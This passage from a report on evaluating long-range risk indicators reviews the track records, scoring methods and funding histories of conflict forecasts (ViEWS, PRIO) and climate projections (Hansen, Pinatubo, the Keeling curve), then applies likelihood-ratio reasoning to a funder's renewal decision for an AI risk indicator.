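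False alarms also fell, so the drop from 79% to 70% does not by itself mean that the model had become worse at ranking countries. Among 100 countries, 15 of them in conflict, the backtest rates would give about 12 correct flags and 7 false alarms, and the later rates 10 or 11 correct flags and 3 false alarms. Both counts would fall if the model simply gave lower probabilities overall.

The hit rate also overstates the model's usefulness for early warning. Many of the conflicts in any given year are continuing from earlier years, and these are the easiest to predict. Nygård and colleagues found that the model was good at separating countries that have civil wars from those that never do, but poor at predicting when a war would start. It predicted conflict in Burkina Faso in 2015 and the end of the war in Sri Lanka. It missed the wars that began in Libya and Syria in 2011, after the Arab Spring,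 and it had no variable for such political upheaval.

The forecasts had the share of countries in conflict falling from about 15% in 2009 to 7% in 2050, with an especially strong decline in Western Asia and North Africa. This made missing Libya and Syria worse than two ordinary errors, because a government that relied on the forecasts would have been most reassured about the region where both countries were about to collapse. In their full evaluation, *Can We Predict Armed Conflict?*, Hegre, Nygård and Landsverk (2021) acknowledge that the model missed important regional shifts and did worse on low-level conflict than on major wars, but they still judge the forecasts meaningful and reasonably accurate.

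Outside researchers were less positive. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) re-examined a model from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the U.S. Central Intelligence Agency. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues had reported in *A global model for forecasting political instability* that this model could tell unstable countries from stable ones two years ahead with more than 80% accuracy. Bowlsby and colleagues found that its accuracy peaked in 1995–2004, the years its developers had used to test it, and was relatively poor afterwards, and that the Arab uprisings explained only part of the decline. They found similar problems with the PRIO forecasts.

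Their explanation is that the causes of instability change over time. Selection could produce the same pattern, since researchers are more likely to publish a model that did well in its test period. Either way, a funder should expect a new indicator to do somewhat worse in use than in its backtest. Even without that drop, a model with 80% accuracy gives mostly false warnings when events are rare. If instability begins in 2% of country-years, and the model correctly classifies 80% of those and 80% of the rest, only about 8% of its warnings will be right.

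### Fifteen countries at risk of genocide

The Atrocity Forecasting Project, an academic group, ranked 142 countries by their risk of a new genocide or politicide in 2011–2015 and published the top 15 as a warning list. Experts disagree about which events count, so Goldsmith and Butcher scored the list against three sources: warnings from the United Nations' special advisers, cases that Genocide Watch had moved to its "extermination" stage, and the Political Instability Task Force's dataset, which the project had used to build its model.

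| Source of outcomes | Cases | On the list | True positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN warnings | 12 | 4 | 33% | 0.86 |
| Genocide Watch | 9 | 4 | 44% | 0.81 |
| Political Instability Task Force | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.96 |

Only one event, Iraq in 2014, appears in all three sources. The UN row seems to leave out Burundi, which was on the list and received a warning in 2015. Including it would make the result 5 of 13, or 38%.

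With so few cases, the differences between the rows mean very little. For 4 hits in 9, the exact 95% interval for the true positive rate runs from about 14% to 79%. If the true rate were 14%, four or more hits would have a 2.5% chance, and if it were 79%, four or fewer would have the same chance. For one hit in two, the interval runs from 1% to 99%.

The AUC of 0.96 is based on the same two cases and is slightly higher than the published list allows. Iraq was outside the top 15, so at least 14 countries without an onset ranked above it. Even if the other case, the Central African Republic, ranked first, the AUC could not exceed 0.95. The project may have calculated the 0.96 from a slightly different ranking.

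The project's list of 15 countries did better than chance, since 15 countries drawn at random would include four or more of Genocide Watch's nine less than 1% of the time. It also did about as well as the only comparable forecasts, by the genocide scholars Barbara Harff and Ted Gurr. Their 2011 list of 20 countries included four of the 13 that received UN warnings, and the project's list included five. Goldsmith and Butcher found no statistically significant difference between the two lists.

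But much of this record does not test advance warning. The model used data only up to 2010, but the project published its list in 2012, and all four of the Genocide Watch hits (Syria, Libya, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo) date from 2011. These hits are still useful as a backtest, but the developers knew about that year's events when they published. Genocide Watch recorded three further cases in 2014, in Iraq, Nigeria and South Sudan, and none was on the list.

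The warnings that came true after publication are more impressive. The Central African Republic was first on the list, and Goldsmith and Butcher point out that the International Crisis Group, which monitors conflicts, expressed serious concern about it only after a coup in 2013. Myanmar was sixth, and the UN advisers warned about it in 2013 and 2015.

The next list, for 2016–2020, dropped Myanmar. In 2017 its army killed thousands of Rohingya and drove hundreds of thousands more into Bangladesh, a campaign the U.S. government later declared a genocide. A funder who renewed the project because its first list had identified Myanmar would have received no warning of this from the second.

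### Monthly forecasts up to three years ahead

ViEWS, a forecasting system run by Uppsala University and PRIO, was designed so that its forecasts could be scored much sooner. Since mid-2018 it has published new forecasts every month, each set covering the following 36 months. The early versions gave the probability of three kinds of violence in Africa, for whole countries and for squares about 55 km across. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program releases preliminary counts of deaths every month, so the team can score a one-month forecast almost at once but has to wait three years to score a 36-month forecast.

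*ViEWS2020* (Hegre, Bell and colleagues, 2021) scored the forecasts published from July 2018 to December 2019. These included 18 sets of one-month forecasts that could be checked, but only one set of 18-month forecasts and none with a longer lead time. The forecasts were roughly as accurate as expected from the backtest.

The funding cycle left little time to check the longest forecasts. The first major grant, about €2.5 million from the European Research Council, ran from January 2017 to December 2021, according to Opendata, web and dolomites' *Project "ViEWS" data sheet*. The team needed about 18 months to start publishing, so the first 36-month forecasts did not resolve until mid-2021. Only about half a dozen monthly sets could have resolved before the grant ended.

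Good one-month scores are also weak evidence about the 36-month forecasts, because the two rely on different information. ViEWS combines many models into one joint forecast, called an *ensemble*, and from 2020 it trained and weighted them separately for each lead time. Models that use recent violence matter most one month ahead, so a year of accurate one-month forecasts would mostly confirm that current wars tend to continue. Three years ahead, the most important model is one of slow-changing social and economic conditions.

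The backtest of the first version shows how much of the system's accuracy came from recent violence. In *ViEWS*, Hegre, Allansson and colleagues tested that version on African countries in 2015–2017. Their table includes AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. *Precision* is the share of flags that turn out to be right. AUPR summarises precision across all thresholds, so it falls when a system raises many false alarms.

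| Forecast | AUC | AUPR | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country's long-run share of months with conflict | 0.824 | 0.675 | 0.125 |
| The same, plus recent conflict history | 0.944 | 0.851 | 0.066 |
| Full ensemble | 0.956 | 0.869 | 0.093 |

Adding recent conflict history brought most of the improvement. The full ensemble ranked countries slightly better than that simple model but had a clearly worse Brier score. Its developers first suggested that it made more high-probability forecasts and that the Brier score penalized these too heavily. Two years later they gave a more convincing explanation. They had averaged all the models with equal weight, including several poor ones, which pulled the probabilities toward the middle and left few forecasts above 75% or below 5%. Weighting the models by performance, along with other changes, cut the Brier score from 0.097 to 0.075 in a test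 on 2016–2018.

For the small squares, the AUC was almost as high, at 0.948, but the AUPR was only 0.277. Violence is so rare at that scale that even a low false positive rate produces many more false alarms than correct warnings. Anyone building an indicator of rare AI harms should report AUPR or precision as well as AUC, because most of a system's warnings can be false even when its AUC is 0.95.

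Country forecasts also became less accurate further into the future. AUPR was above 0.90 for the first six months and closer to 0.80 in the second and third years. AUPR hardly changed for the squares, probably because the same places in Africa tend to stay violent for years.

### Competitions against "no change"

Publishing everything allowed others to test the system. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, a 2025 working paper, compares the 2020 version of ViEWS with a no-change forecast and reports that ViEWS did substantially better on most measures, although the no-change forecast stayed competitive on the Brier score. The paper's own model, HydraNet, uses only the pattern of past violence, with no economic or political data. It beat ViEWS for all three kinds of violence on average precision, a measure similar to AUPR. This is consistent with the older finding that variables that help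 explain wars may add little to forecasts of them.

Other developers compare their models with forecasts that ViEWS issued before the events. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) uses four six-month periods in 2022 and 2023, and *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) uses the year to July 2025. These forecasts are a stricter baseline than a rerun of the old model, because later revisions to the data or code cannot have improved them. But a six-month comparison puts ViEWS at a disadvantage, as *The geometry of conflict* acknowledges, because ViEWS was designed to forecast up to 36 months ahead.

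The ViEWS team has also run open competitions. In the first, researchers predicted changes in the number of deaths. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* that most of the entries scored worse than a forecast of no change on common measures. One reason is that 87% of country-months and 99% of the monthly readings for small grid squares have no deaths. A forecast of no change is exactly right in most of these cases, while a model that predicts new wars loses points each time it predicts one too early.

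The organisers responded by changing the question. The second competition, with 13 teams, asked for a full probability distribution over the number of deaths. A 60% chance of one death and a 1% chance of 60 deaths have the same average, 0.6, but an aid agency would prepare for them very differently. The main score was the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

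Here F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, y is the actual number, and the bracketed term is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for "will there be at most x deaths?" over every x, so a lower score is better.

The baselines also became harder to beat. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), which describes one entry, explains a baseline called "conflictology". Its forecast for every month of 2018 treats a place's 12 monthly death counts from November 2016 to October 2017 as equally likely outcomes. This requires no theory of conflict, yet it gives a range of outcomes and assigns a higher risk to places with recent violence.

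Each team had to forecast July 2024 to June 2025 from data that ended in April 2024. One year is too little evidence for a firm ranking, so teams also submitted backtests for 2018–2023, and the organisers planned to weight the two parts about equally. An outside committee that included users of such forecasts was to judge the entries. Meanwhile, a public dashboard showed new scores every month. AI forecasters could copy nearly all of this, including publishing a result in which most of the sophisticated models lost.

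### What kept the money coming

ViEWS has had to find new funders several times. After the first grant, the European Research Council paid for an 18-month project to explore the system's financial viability, according to CORDIS, the EU's research database. Later support included $700,000 from the Complex Risk Analytics Fund, which pays for data on humanitarian crises, and contracts with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

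PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), the annual report to that fund, shows what a funder wanted to know. The form has 15 questions with a rating scale. One is about accuracy, completeness and reliability, and PRIO answered it by citing peer review and a systematic validation process, without giving a score. Most of the others are about openness, partnerships and use. The funder also asked for at least three examples of forecasts that informed decisions.

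PRIO had difficulty supplying them. It knows that the British, German and Canadian governments use the forecasts, but it is "rarely made privy" to how because of political sensitivities. It rated its influence on funding decisions at three out of five. The clearest case was the FAO, which is developing a scheme to release money before a food crisis and plans to use a conflict index based on the forecasts, but the scheme had not started. PRIO could also count downloads, including more than 5,500 from one humanitarian data site in 2025, though these show interest and not whether anyone acted differently.

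ViEWS kept its funding with good published scores and limited evidence of impact. It is hard to tell which mattered more. The scores may have persuaded the FAO and others to try the forecasts, even if the fund's form had few questions about scores.

Maintenance problems were a more immediate threat than bad forecasts. A database the team built in 2020–21 became extremely hard to maintain, partly because of staff changes, and could not support worldwide forecasts for small areas without extensive rewriting. Rebuilding the system cost more than planned and delayed the forecasts of humanitarian need that the $700,000 was meant to produce. PRIO also blamed an informal organisation split between two institutions. An indicator with a ten-year lead time will probably outlast several databases and most of its original staff, and a grant that pays only for new research does not fund anyone to maintain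 the indicator.

The Political Instability Task Force had a simpler arrangement, with the CIA as its sponsor. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) came out of its work. The task force issued its first major report in 1995 and was still updating its data in 2017, although its best-known model had by then been losing accuracy for years. A sponsor whose analysts can use the work directly may care less about published scores, but the CIA's reasons for continuing are not public.

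Two earlier systems closed. Aid organisations, researchers and UN bodies set up the Forum on Early Warning and Early Response (FEWER) in the late 1990s, after the Rwandan genocide, and its secretariat shut down in the mid-2000s. The Swiss institute swisspeace started FAST in 1998 with Swiss government money. Local observers reported events, and analysts used the reports to regularly assess whether tensions were rising. FAST closed in 2008 when its funding ended.

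The gap between warning and response, in which analysts raise the alarm but governments do not act, is a common and plausible explanation for such failures. But it does not explain why some systems closed and others survived, since governments ignore warnings from both. FEWER and FAST mostly produced written analysis and trend charts rather than dated probabilities. Their funders therefore had no simple way to score their accuracy, so the closures do not show that inaccurate forecasters lose their funding.

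The cause is much clearer for FEWS NET, the famine early-warning network that the U.S. Agency for International Development founded in 1985. The network depended on the U.S. government. When President Trump froze U.S. foreign aid in January 2025, the agency's contractors had to stop work and the network's website went offline. It began to return in the middle of the year. A month before the freeze, FEWS NET had withdrawn a famine alert for northern Gaza after the U.S. ambassador to Israel publicly disputed its population figures. The freeze covered almost all foreign aid, so it would have stopped the network even without that dispute.

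The interruption also left a gap in the forecasting record. Researchers can still find out how hungry people were in spring 2025, but they can't recreate the forecast FEWS NET's analysts would have made that February, because anyone writing it now could know what followed. ViEWS is less vulnerable to this because its code and forecasts are public. If it stopped for six months, someone else could run its code on archived data and recover most of the missing forecasts.

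## What climate projection did while it waited

PRIO could score its long-range conflict forecasts against nine years of data. Climate modellers had to wait longer, because the warming they predicted took decades to stand out from the year-to-year variation in global temperature. They also needed to know how much carbon dioxide and other gases people would release, which no model of the atmosphere can predict. A climate *projection* is therefore a conditional forecast, in which the modeller assumes a path for these emissions and calculates the warming that would follow.

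### Seventeen projections, scored two ways

The first systematic scoring was *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020), which examined projections of average surface temperature published from 1970 to 2007. An early paper qualified if it gave both a future temperature path and the carbon dioxide levels behind it. Eleven qualified: three from 1970 (by Manabe, Mitchell and Benson), then Rasool and Schneider (1971), Sawyer (1972), Broecker (1975), the economist Nordhaus (1977), Schneider and Thompson (1981), two by James Hansen's group at NASA (1981 and 1988), and Manabe and Stouffer (1993). Some contained several scenarios, so together they supplied 14 projections. The first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), from 1990, 1995 and 2001, supplied three more. Hausfather and colleagues also scored the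 IPCC's 2007 report but left it out of the main count, because ten years of data were too few to show much.

Each test covered the years from the projection's publication to 2017 or to the projection's last year, whichever came first. Modellers sometimes tune a model to past temperatures, but they could not have tuned one to years that had not yet happened.

The first comparison was between the projected and observed rates of warming. Hausfather and colleagues called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. They also gave it a skill score, which for a single trend comes to roughly

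skill = 1 − |projected trend − observed trend| / |observed trend|

A perfect projection scores 1, and one that does no better than a no-change forecast scores 0.

The second comparison allows for wrong guesses about emissions. *Forcing* is the push on the climate from greenhouse gases and other causes, in watts per square metre (W/m²). Dividing warming by the change in forcing shows how strongly a model responds to a given push:

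implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

where 3.7 W/m² is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. If a projection has 0.6 °C of warming while forcing rises by 1.2 W/m², its implied response is 1.85 °C per doubling. Hausfather and colleagues calculated the same quantity for the real world from five temperature records and 1,000 estimates of how human-caused forcing had changed.

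Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming over time, four were too warm and three were too cool. Fourteen were consistent with observed warming per unit of forcing. The table shows eight of them.

| Projection | Years scored | Warming over time | Skill | Warming per unit of forcing | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 1970–2000 | consistent | 0.91 | too high | 0.41 |
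| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 1971–2000 | too low | 0.19 | too low | 0.42 |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 1972–2000 | consistent | 0.83 | consistent | 0.83 |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | 1977–2017 | too high | 0.67 | consistent | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 1988–2017 | too high | 0.38 | consistent | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 1988–2017 | too high | 0.48 | consistent | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 1988–2017 | too low | 0.66 | too high | 0.28 |
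| IPCC, 1990 | 1990–2017 | consistent | 0.63 | consistent | 0.86 |

The rise from 10 to 14 makes the correction look more helpful than it was. Average skill was 0.69 under both methods, and of the 17 projections, eight scored higher under the second method, eight scored lower and one stayed the same. The uncertainty ranges also tend to be wider under the second method, because past forcing is uncertain, and a projection with a wider range is more easily counted as consistent. Range width affects the results within the first method too. The IPCC's 1990 projection counted as consistent with a skill of 0.63, while Schneider and Thompson's did not with a skill of 0.76, partly because a longer record had narrowed the range around theirs.

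The 17 results are also far from independent. Three come from one model, and all 17 describe the same planet over overlapping years. "No change" was a weak baseline for the later projections, since warming had begun by 1990 and a straight line through recent decades would have been harder to beat. The projections from the early 1970s are more impressive because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for several decades, and extrapolating that trend would have given the wrong direction.

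### Hansen's 1988 projection

Hansen's group published three scenarios in 1988, and his testimony to the U.S. Senate that year made them famous. Emissions grew quickly in Scenario A and were cut drastically in Scenario C. The group called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three".

By 2017, Scenario B had projected about 54% more warming than occurred. A funder who looked only at temperature would have concluded that the model was much too sensitive. But forcing in Scenario B had also risen 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened, mostly because the group expected more methane and more halocarbons, industrial gases that include the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Dividing one error by the other gives

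1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21

so the model warmed about 21% too much for the forcing it received. That is within the uncertainty of the observations. Part of the remaining error may come from the thermometers. Models report air temperature everywhere, whereas the observed records use water temperature at sea, and in later models a record combined in that way rises about 7% more slowly. If the same holds for Hansen's model, the excess falls to about 13%.

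The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, is one reason halocarbons grew more slowly than Scenario B assumed. Scoring a model by the actual inputs therefore also helps when people act on a warning. If governments had cut emissions because of Hansen's testimony, the temperature forecast would have been too high, but anyone could still have checked whether the smaller forcing produced the amount of warming the model implied.

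### When the correction is fair

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. objected to this kind of defence in a comment on *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019), a blog post by Gavin Schmidt, one of Hausfather's co-authors. He thought Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". He did not blame Hansen for failing to foresee emissions, but he thought the scenarios were supposed to bracket the future and that the observed record, as of 2008, lay outside them. Another commenter replied that a doctor who states the cancer risk from smoking one and two packs of cigarettes a day has not made a mistake if the patient smokes one and a half.

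In the longer record, observed warming to 2017 lies between Scenarios B and C, which supports the reply on the narrow point. Otherwise, the right score depends on the decision being made, so a scorer should report two errors. A city planner in 1988 who wanted to know the temperature in 2017 needed both the emissions and the physics to be right, and Scenario B was 54% too warm. The error was 21% for a government deciding whether to cut emissions, which needed to know how much warming a given amount of gas would cause.

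A correction like this could excuse any failure if forecasters could choose it afterwards. They couldn't here, because the modellers had published their assumed carbon dioxide levels in advance, other researchers estimated the actual forcing, and Hausfather and colleagues applied one formula to every projection, including those whose scores it lowered. Mitchell's 1970 projection had one of the best scores on temperature, but the correction showed that two errors had cancelled out. Like other early models, it assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing at once, without the delay caused by the oceans, which made it too sensitive. It also counted only carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low.

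A model can still fail. Rasool and Schneider's 1971 projection was too cool under both methods. By 1975, Schneider had found the main faults, including a missing water vapour effect, and his 1981 calculation with Thompson did far better.

The correction also has weaknesses. Gavin Schmidt acknowledges that the true forcing remains uncertain, chiefly because of aerosols, the fine particles that reflect sunlight. The correction also works badly when forcing does not rise steadily. In Scenario C, forcing levels off after 2000, but temperature keeps rising because the oceans are still responding to the earlier increase. Dividing the temperature change by the small change in forcing makes the model look far too sensitive, even though the same model passed in Scenarios A and B. And because the formula starts from forcing, it does not detect errors in calculating how much of the emitted gas stays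 in the air, which is a question of science rather than human choices.

### A volcano as a test

Climate modellers could also test their models on changes faster than the slow trend. The six-hour forecasts described earlier test fast processes in the air, and the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 provided a test that lasted a couple of years. The eruption put some 20 to 30 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer above most weather, where it formed a mist that reflected sunlight. Before anyone knew the result, The Christian Science Monitor's *'Acid Test' of Volcano-Climate Tie* reported that Hansen called it "an acid test" of his ability to simulate climate.

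By September 1991, early measurements suggested that the forcing from Mount Pinatubo's eruption would be about 1.7 times that of El Chichón, the Mexican volcano that erupted in 1982. Hansen's group put this estimate into the model it had used for its 1988 projection. *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1992) forecast that strong cooling would begin in late 1991 and peak in late 1992, and that record warmth would return later in the decade. *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a news item in *Science*, put the predicted cooling at about half a degree Celsius.

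The Earth's surface did cool by up to 0.5 °C in 1992. *The impact of Mount Pinatubo on world-wide temperatures* (Parker, Wilson and colleagues) dates the strongest cooling to the middle of the year. *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation*, a follow-up by Hansen's group (Sato, Ruedy and colleagues, 1996), puts it in the autumn. The predicted warming also followed, and 1998 set a record for warmth.

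The forecast missed some details. On average the cooling was slightly smaller than the model predicted, and two northern winters were about 0.4 °C warmer than forecast. The mist also kept the stratosphere warm for longer than in the model. Sato and colleagues traced this last error to an input. They had assumed that the droplets would shrink within months, as they had after El Chichón, but Pinatubo's grew for about a year.

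A simple energy balance shows which part of the model the eruption tested:

C × dT/dt = F − λT

Here T is the temperature change, F the forcing, C the heat needed to warm the surface by one degree, and λ the extra heat that escapes to space for each degree of warming. If a forcing lasts for centuries, T settles at F/λ, so the long-run change depends on λ. In the first year T is still small, so λT is also small and the change depends mainly on F and C. Suppose F is −3 W/m² for one year and C is 8 watt-years per square metre per degree. A planet that would eventually warm by 1.5 °C from doubled carbon dioxide then cools by 0.32 °C, and one that would eventually warm by 3 °C cools by 0.35 °C, a difference that would be hard to measure.

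Pinatubo was therefore good evidence that the model calculated the forcing and the early response correctly, but weak evidence about climate sensitivity, as Sato and colleagues recognised. The *Science* item made a similarly limited claim, that the result validated "at least one component" of the models.

Other researchers later used the eruption to test water vapour feedback, which does matter in the long run. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and cooler air holds less. In *Global Cooling After the Eruption of Mount Pinatubo*, Soden, Wetherald and colleagues (2002) showed that their model reproduced the drying of the atmosphere after the eruption. They then ran it with and without the feedback and found that the drying had been important in amplifying the cooling.

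A forecast might match one eruption by luck, so it helps to check the models against earlier ones. Sato and colleagues averaged the temperatures after the five large eruptions since 1880 and found a maximum cooling of about 0.25 ± 0.1 °C. Models typically gave about 0.5 °C for eruptions of this size, so the close match for Pinatubo probably makes them look a little more accurate than they are.

### Common scenarios and old projections

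Hausfather and colleagues had to recover much of the early record by hand. They recalculated the forcings from published formulas and tables where they could, and otherwise measured them off printed graphs. They did the work without dedicated funding and put their code and data online.

Recent projections are easier to score. Since the mid-1990s, modelling centres have worked mainly through the IPCC and a series of joint exercises, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Projects, which include the CMIP5 and CMIP6 model generations used to retest emergent constraints. The centres run their models on the same set of assumed futures and deposit the results in a shared archive. Because the inputs are the same, any disagreement between two models comes from the models themselves. The assumed futures range from very low emissions to very high ones, so at least one is likely to be fairly close to what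 happens. The results also remain available after the people who produced them have moved on.

The projection in the IPCC's 2007 report came from such an exercise. Its skill score after ten years was 0.56, with a range of 0.35 to 0.92. Each further year of temperature data should narrow that range at almost no expense.

Hansen's group did something similar on a small scale. It froze a 1994 version of its model for a set of Pinatubo experiments, and planned to freeze better versions in later years and run them with the same forcings. Researchers can then tell whether a conclusion changed because the model improved or because someone changed the inputs.

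Virtually all of the old climate models were obsolete by the time anyone scored them. Their success is still relevant to current models because the basic physics has not changed. An AI indicator may lack that continuity. If its tests, its data and the kind of AI system it measures have all changed by the time the outcome arrives, a good score for the 2026 version would be weak evidence about the version then in use.

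### A long record on short grants

Researchers can score a projection by its actual inputs only if someone has measured those inputs throughout the period it covers. The longest continuous record of carbon dioxide in the air began in 1958, when Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California took a first reading of 313 parts per million on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The graph of this record is called the Keeling curve. The concentration had reached 427.6 parts per million by 2025, according to *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* (Morgan and Keeling, 2025). Keeling's son Ralph, who took over the record in 2005, co-wrote the paper.

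Roger Revelle, who hired the elder Keeling, had preferred large surveys about once a decade. Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *Keeling Curve Lessons* points out that with only a few scattered readings, critics could reasonably have asked whether the later ones were comparable with the earlier ones, or whether the rise was a random fluctuation. Yearly readings left little room for either doubt.

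The programme had trouble with funding almost from the start. In 1964, budget cuts ordered by Congress shut it down for a time, and it would have ended then if Keeling had not fought for it. During the 1970s and 1980s, officials at the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) tried to move all such measurements to NOAA. The Department of Energy rescued Keeling's programme. However, Scripps Institution of Oceanography also lists the department among the agencies that worked on the consolidation in the early 1980s, which was the most serious threat the programme had faced.

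The programme also had to meet some strange conditions. One, which Morgan and Keeling attribute to a manager at the NSF, was to make two new discoveries a year. This was a poor fit for a record whose value grows with its length. Two of Keeling's important findings appeared in 1995 and 1996, more than 35 years after the first reading. One was that northern lands and seas outside the tropics were absorbing more carbon dioxide than expected, and the other was that the northern growing season had lengthened.

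Scripps Institution of Oceanography reports that good scientific reviews were easier to get than steady money, because the agencies' priorities kept shifting. Funders want to support something new, and a monitoring programme continues existing work. Revkin, in *A Vital Challenge*, quotes the physicist William Happer as saying that Congress asks of such work, "Aren't you finished yet?" Happer thinks that more carbon dioxide is good for the world, yet he supports measuring it. Sundquist and Keeling (2009), in *The Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record*, concluded that the usual distinction between research and "routine" measurement is not very useful for long-term monitoring. Charles David Keeling spent much of his career finding and removing small systematic errors, which is research even if the result is another year of the same record.

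The next crisis came in 2013. The programme had received about $700,000 a year from the NSF and the Department of Energy until the NSF stopped paying around 2010, and Ralph Keeling then cut staff and kept it going on about $350,000, according to Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*. These small sums were similar to what ViEWS received each year from its first large grant. A public appeal brought in only a few small donations. A private partner that had planned 100 monitoring stations was running 25 and had no real customers. Keeling doubted that foundations would help, because a private donor would probably want stable government support first. Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the Department of Energy and the NSF eventually provided enough for "the next few years", according to a notice by Keeling quoted in Rabett (2015).

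A larger threat came in 2025, when the Trump administration proposed a 2026 budget that would have closed the Mauna Loa Observatory and abolished NOAA's research office (Keeling 2025, *Donald Trump's war on climate science has staggering implications*). The record has continued so far. In 2026 Scripps still presented the curve as a daily record (Monroe, *The Keeling Curve*), and Kalau (2026, *Since 1958, instruments high on Mauna Loa have measured the carbon dioxide*) reported that the series had continued despite several interruptions and stood above 420 parts per million. The Met Office, Britain's weather service, still forecasts the next year's readings, most recently in *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2027*. But the record's funding is not secure. Ralph Keeling has set up a foundation to support long environmental records, and in spring 2026 he was still looking for a lasting funding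 arrangement.

### Why keep two programmes

NOAA also measures carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa and publishes its own series in *Trends in CO2*. Charles David Keeling defended this duplication, which must have looked like waste to an official looking for savings. He argued that nobody could guarantee that NOAA's programme would never have problems, and that the measurements were important enough to make twice. A university team can also seek money from many sources, which gives it some protection if one agency withdraws its support.

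The second argument is about accuracy, since scientists can check the two networks' readings against each other where they overlap. This is why a NOAA manager told Scientific American in 2013 that the agency could not simply take over Keeling's stations. A merger would have ended the independence that made a second network scientifically valuable.

By 2025 the two programmes were only partly independent. NOAA ran the observatory, collected samples for Scripps and gave it an annual grant. Since 1995 NOAA had also prepared the tanks of reference gas that research groups around the world use to calibrate their instruments. Suppose each programme has a 2% chance of being interrupted in any year. If the causes are unrelated, both stop in 0.04% of years. If half of each programme's risk comes from a shared cause, such as the closure of the observatory, both stop in about 1% of years, or 25 times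 as often. A second team that depends on the first team's building and budget still catches measurement errors, but it offers much less protection against a funding cut.

### What AI risk lacks

AI forecasters could copy the shared scenarios, the frozen models and the second measuring team, but not the physics. Modellers in 1970 forecast warming at a time of apparent cooling because they knew from theory how carbon dioxide traps heat. AI forecasters have trends, some of them very regular, but no comparably strong theory for predicting when a trend will change. For example, the straight-line trend in OpenAI's pretraining loss looked dependable until early 2026.

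AI risk indicators also lack an input like forcing, which puts carbon dioxide, methane and other causes on a single scale. The nearest equivalent is probably the computing power used in training. A forecaster could predict how many points a capability index will gain for each tenfold increase in computing power, and later score that prediction using the amount companies used. This would be worth doing, but companies often keep the amount private, and better training methods keep changing what a given amount can achieve. It would also cover only capability, and nobody has a unit for how much a new model or a missing safeguard raises the risk of loss of control. Without a formula, if a forecaster blames a failed warning on changed circumstances, reviewers can check that explanation only against any conditional forecasts in the frozen specification.

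Third, AI risk indicators lack natural tests. Five large volcanic eruptions in little more than a century each suddenly disturbed the climate, and the effects appeared within about three years. A comparable test for AI would need a large, abrupt change in research resources and forecasts published before the change's effects were visible. OpenAI's restriction of its Astra model was abrupt, but it hardly changed the total computing power in use. A larger change could show how the pace of research responds to resources, but it would not test the link between faster research and harm, much as the Pinatubo eruption left climate sensitivity largely untested.

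## What to decide when the grant comes up for renewal

At month 30 of a 36-month grant, the funder of a long-range indicator has test results but no outcome. Suppose the indicator has passed a backtest, a set of nested short-horizon checks and a test of its intermediate proxy. Its frozen specification gives a 40% chance of the target outcome after a warning, against a baseline of 15%, and no warning has come yet. The funder must decide whether to keep paying for the indicator. What anyone will do if it gives a warning is a separate decision, which the project lead should help to write down.

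### Combining the test results

Call the indicator *informative* if its 40% forecast is right, and *uninformative* if the chance after a warning is still 15%. Real indicators can fall in between, but two cases are enough to show the method. The funder starts with a probability that the indicator is informative, here 30%, and updates it with a *likelihood ratio* for each test:

likelihood ratio = chance of passing if informative / chance of passing if uninformative

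| Test | Passes if informative | Passes if uninformative | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | 90% | 50% | 1.8 |
| Nested checks | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Proxy test | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |

Each ratio multiplies the odds, which are p / (1 − p). A probability of 30% is odds of 0.43, so three passes give

0.43 × 1.8 × 2 × 1.5 ≈ 2.3

and odds of 2.3 are a probability of about 70%.

This multiplication assumes that the tests are independent, so that, for example, uninformative indicators that passed the backtest are no more likely than other uninformative indicators to pass the nested checks. This assumption is often doubtful. An indicator that merely follows the general pace of AI progress could pass the backtest because progress was fast, then pass the nested checks because progress stayed fast. If the nested checks add nothing beyond the backtest, their ratio is 1 and the result drops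 to 54%. If 60% of the uninformative indicators that passed the backtest would also pass the nested checks, the ratio is 80/60, or 1.33, and the result is 61%.

A failed test needs a ratio too. In the table, an informative indicator fails the nested checks 20% of the time and an uninformative one 60% of the time, so a failure divides the odds that the indicator is informative by three. An indicator that passed the other two tests but failed this one would end with a 28% probability of being informative, slightly below its starting probability.

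### How soft the ratios are

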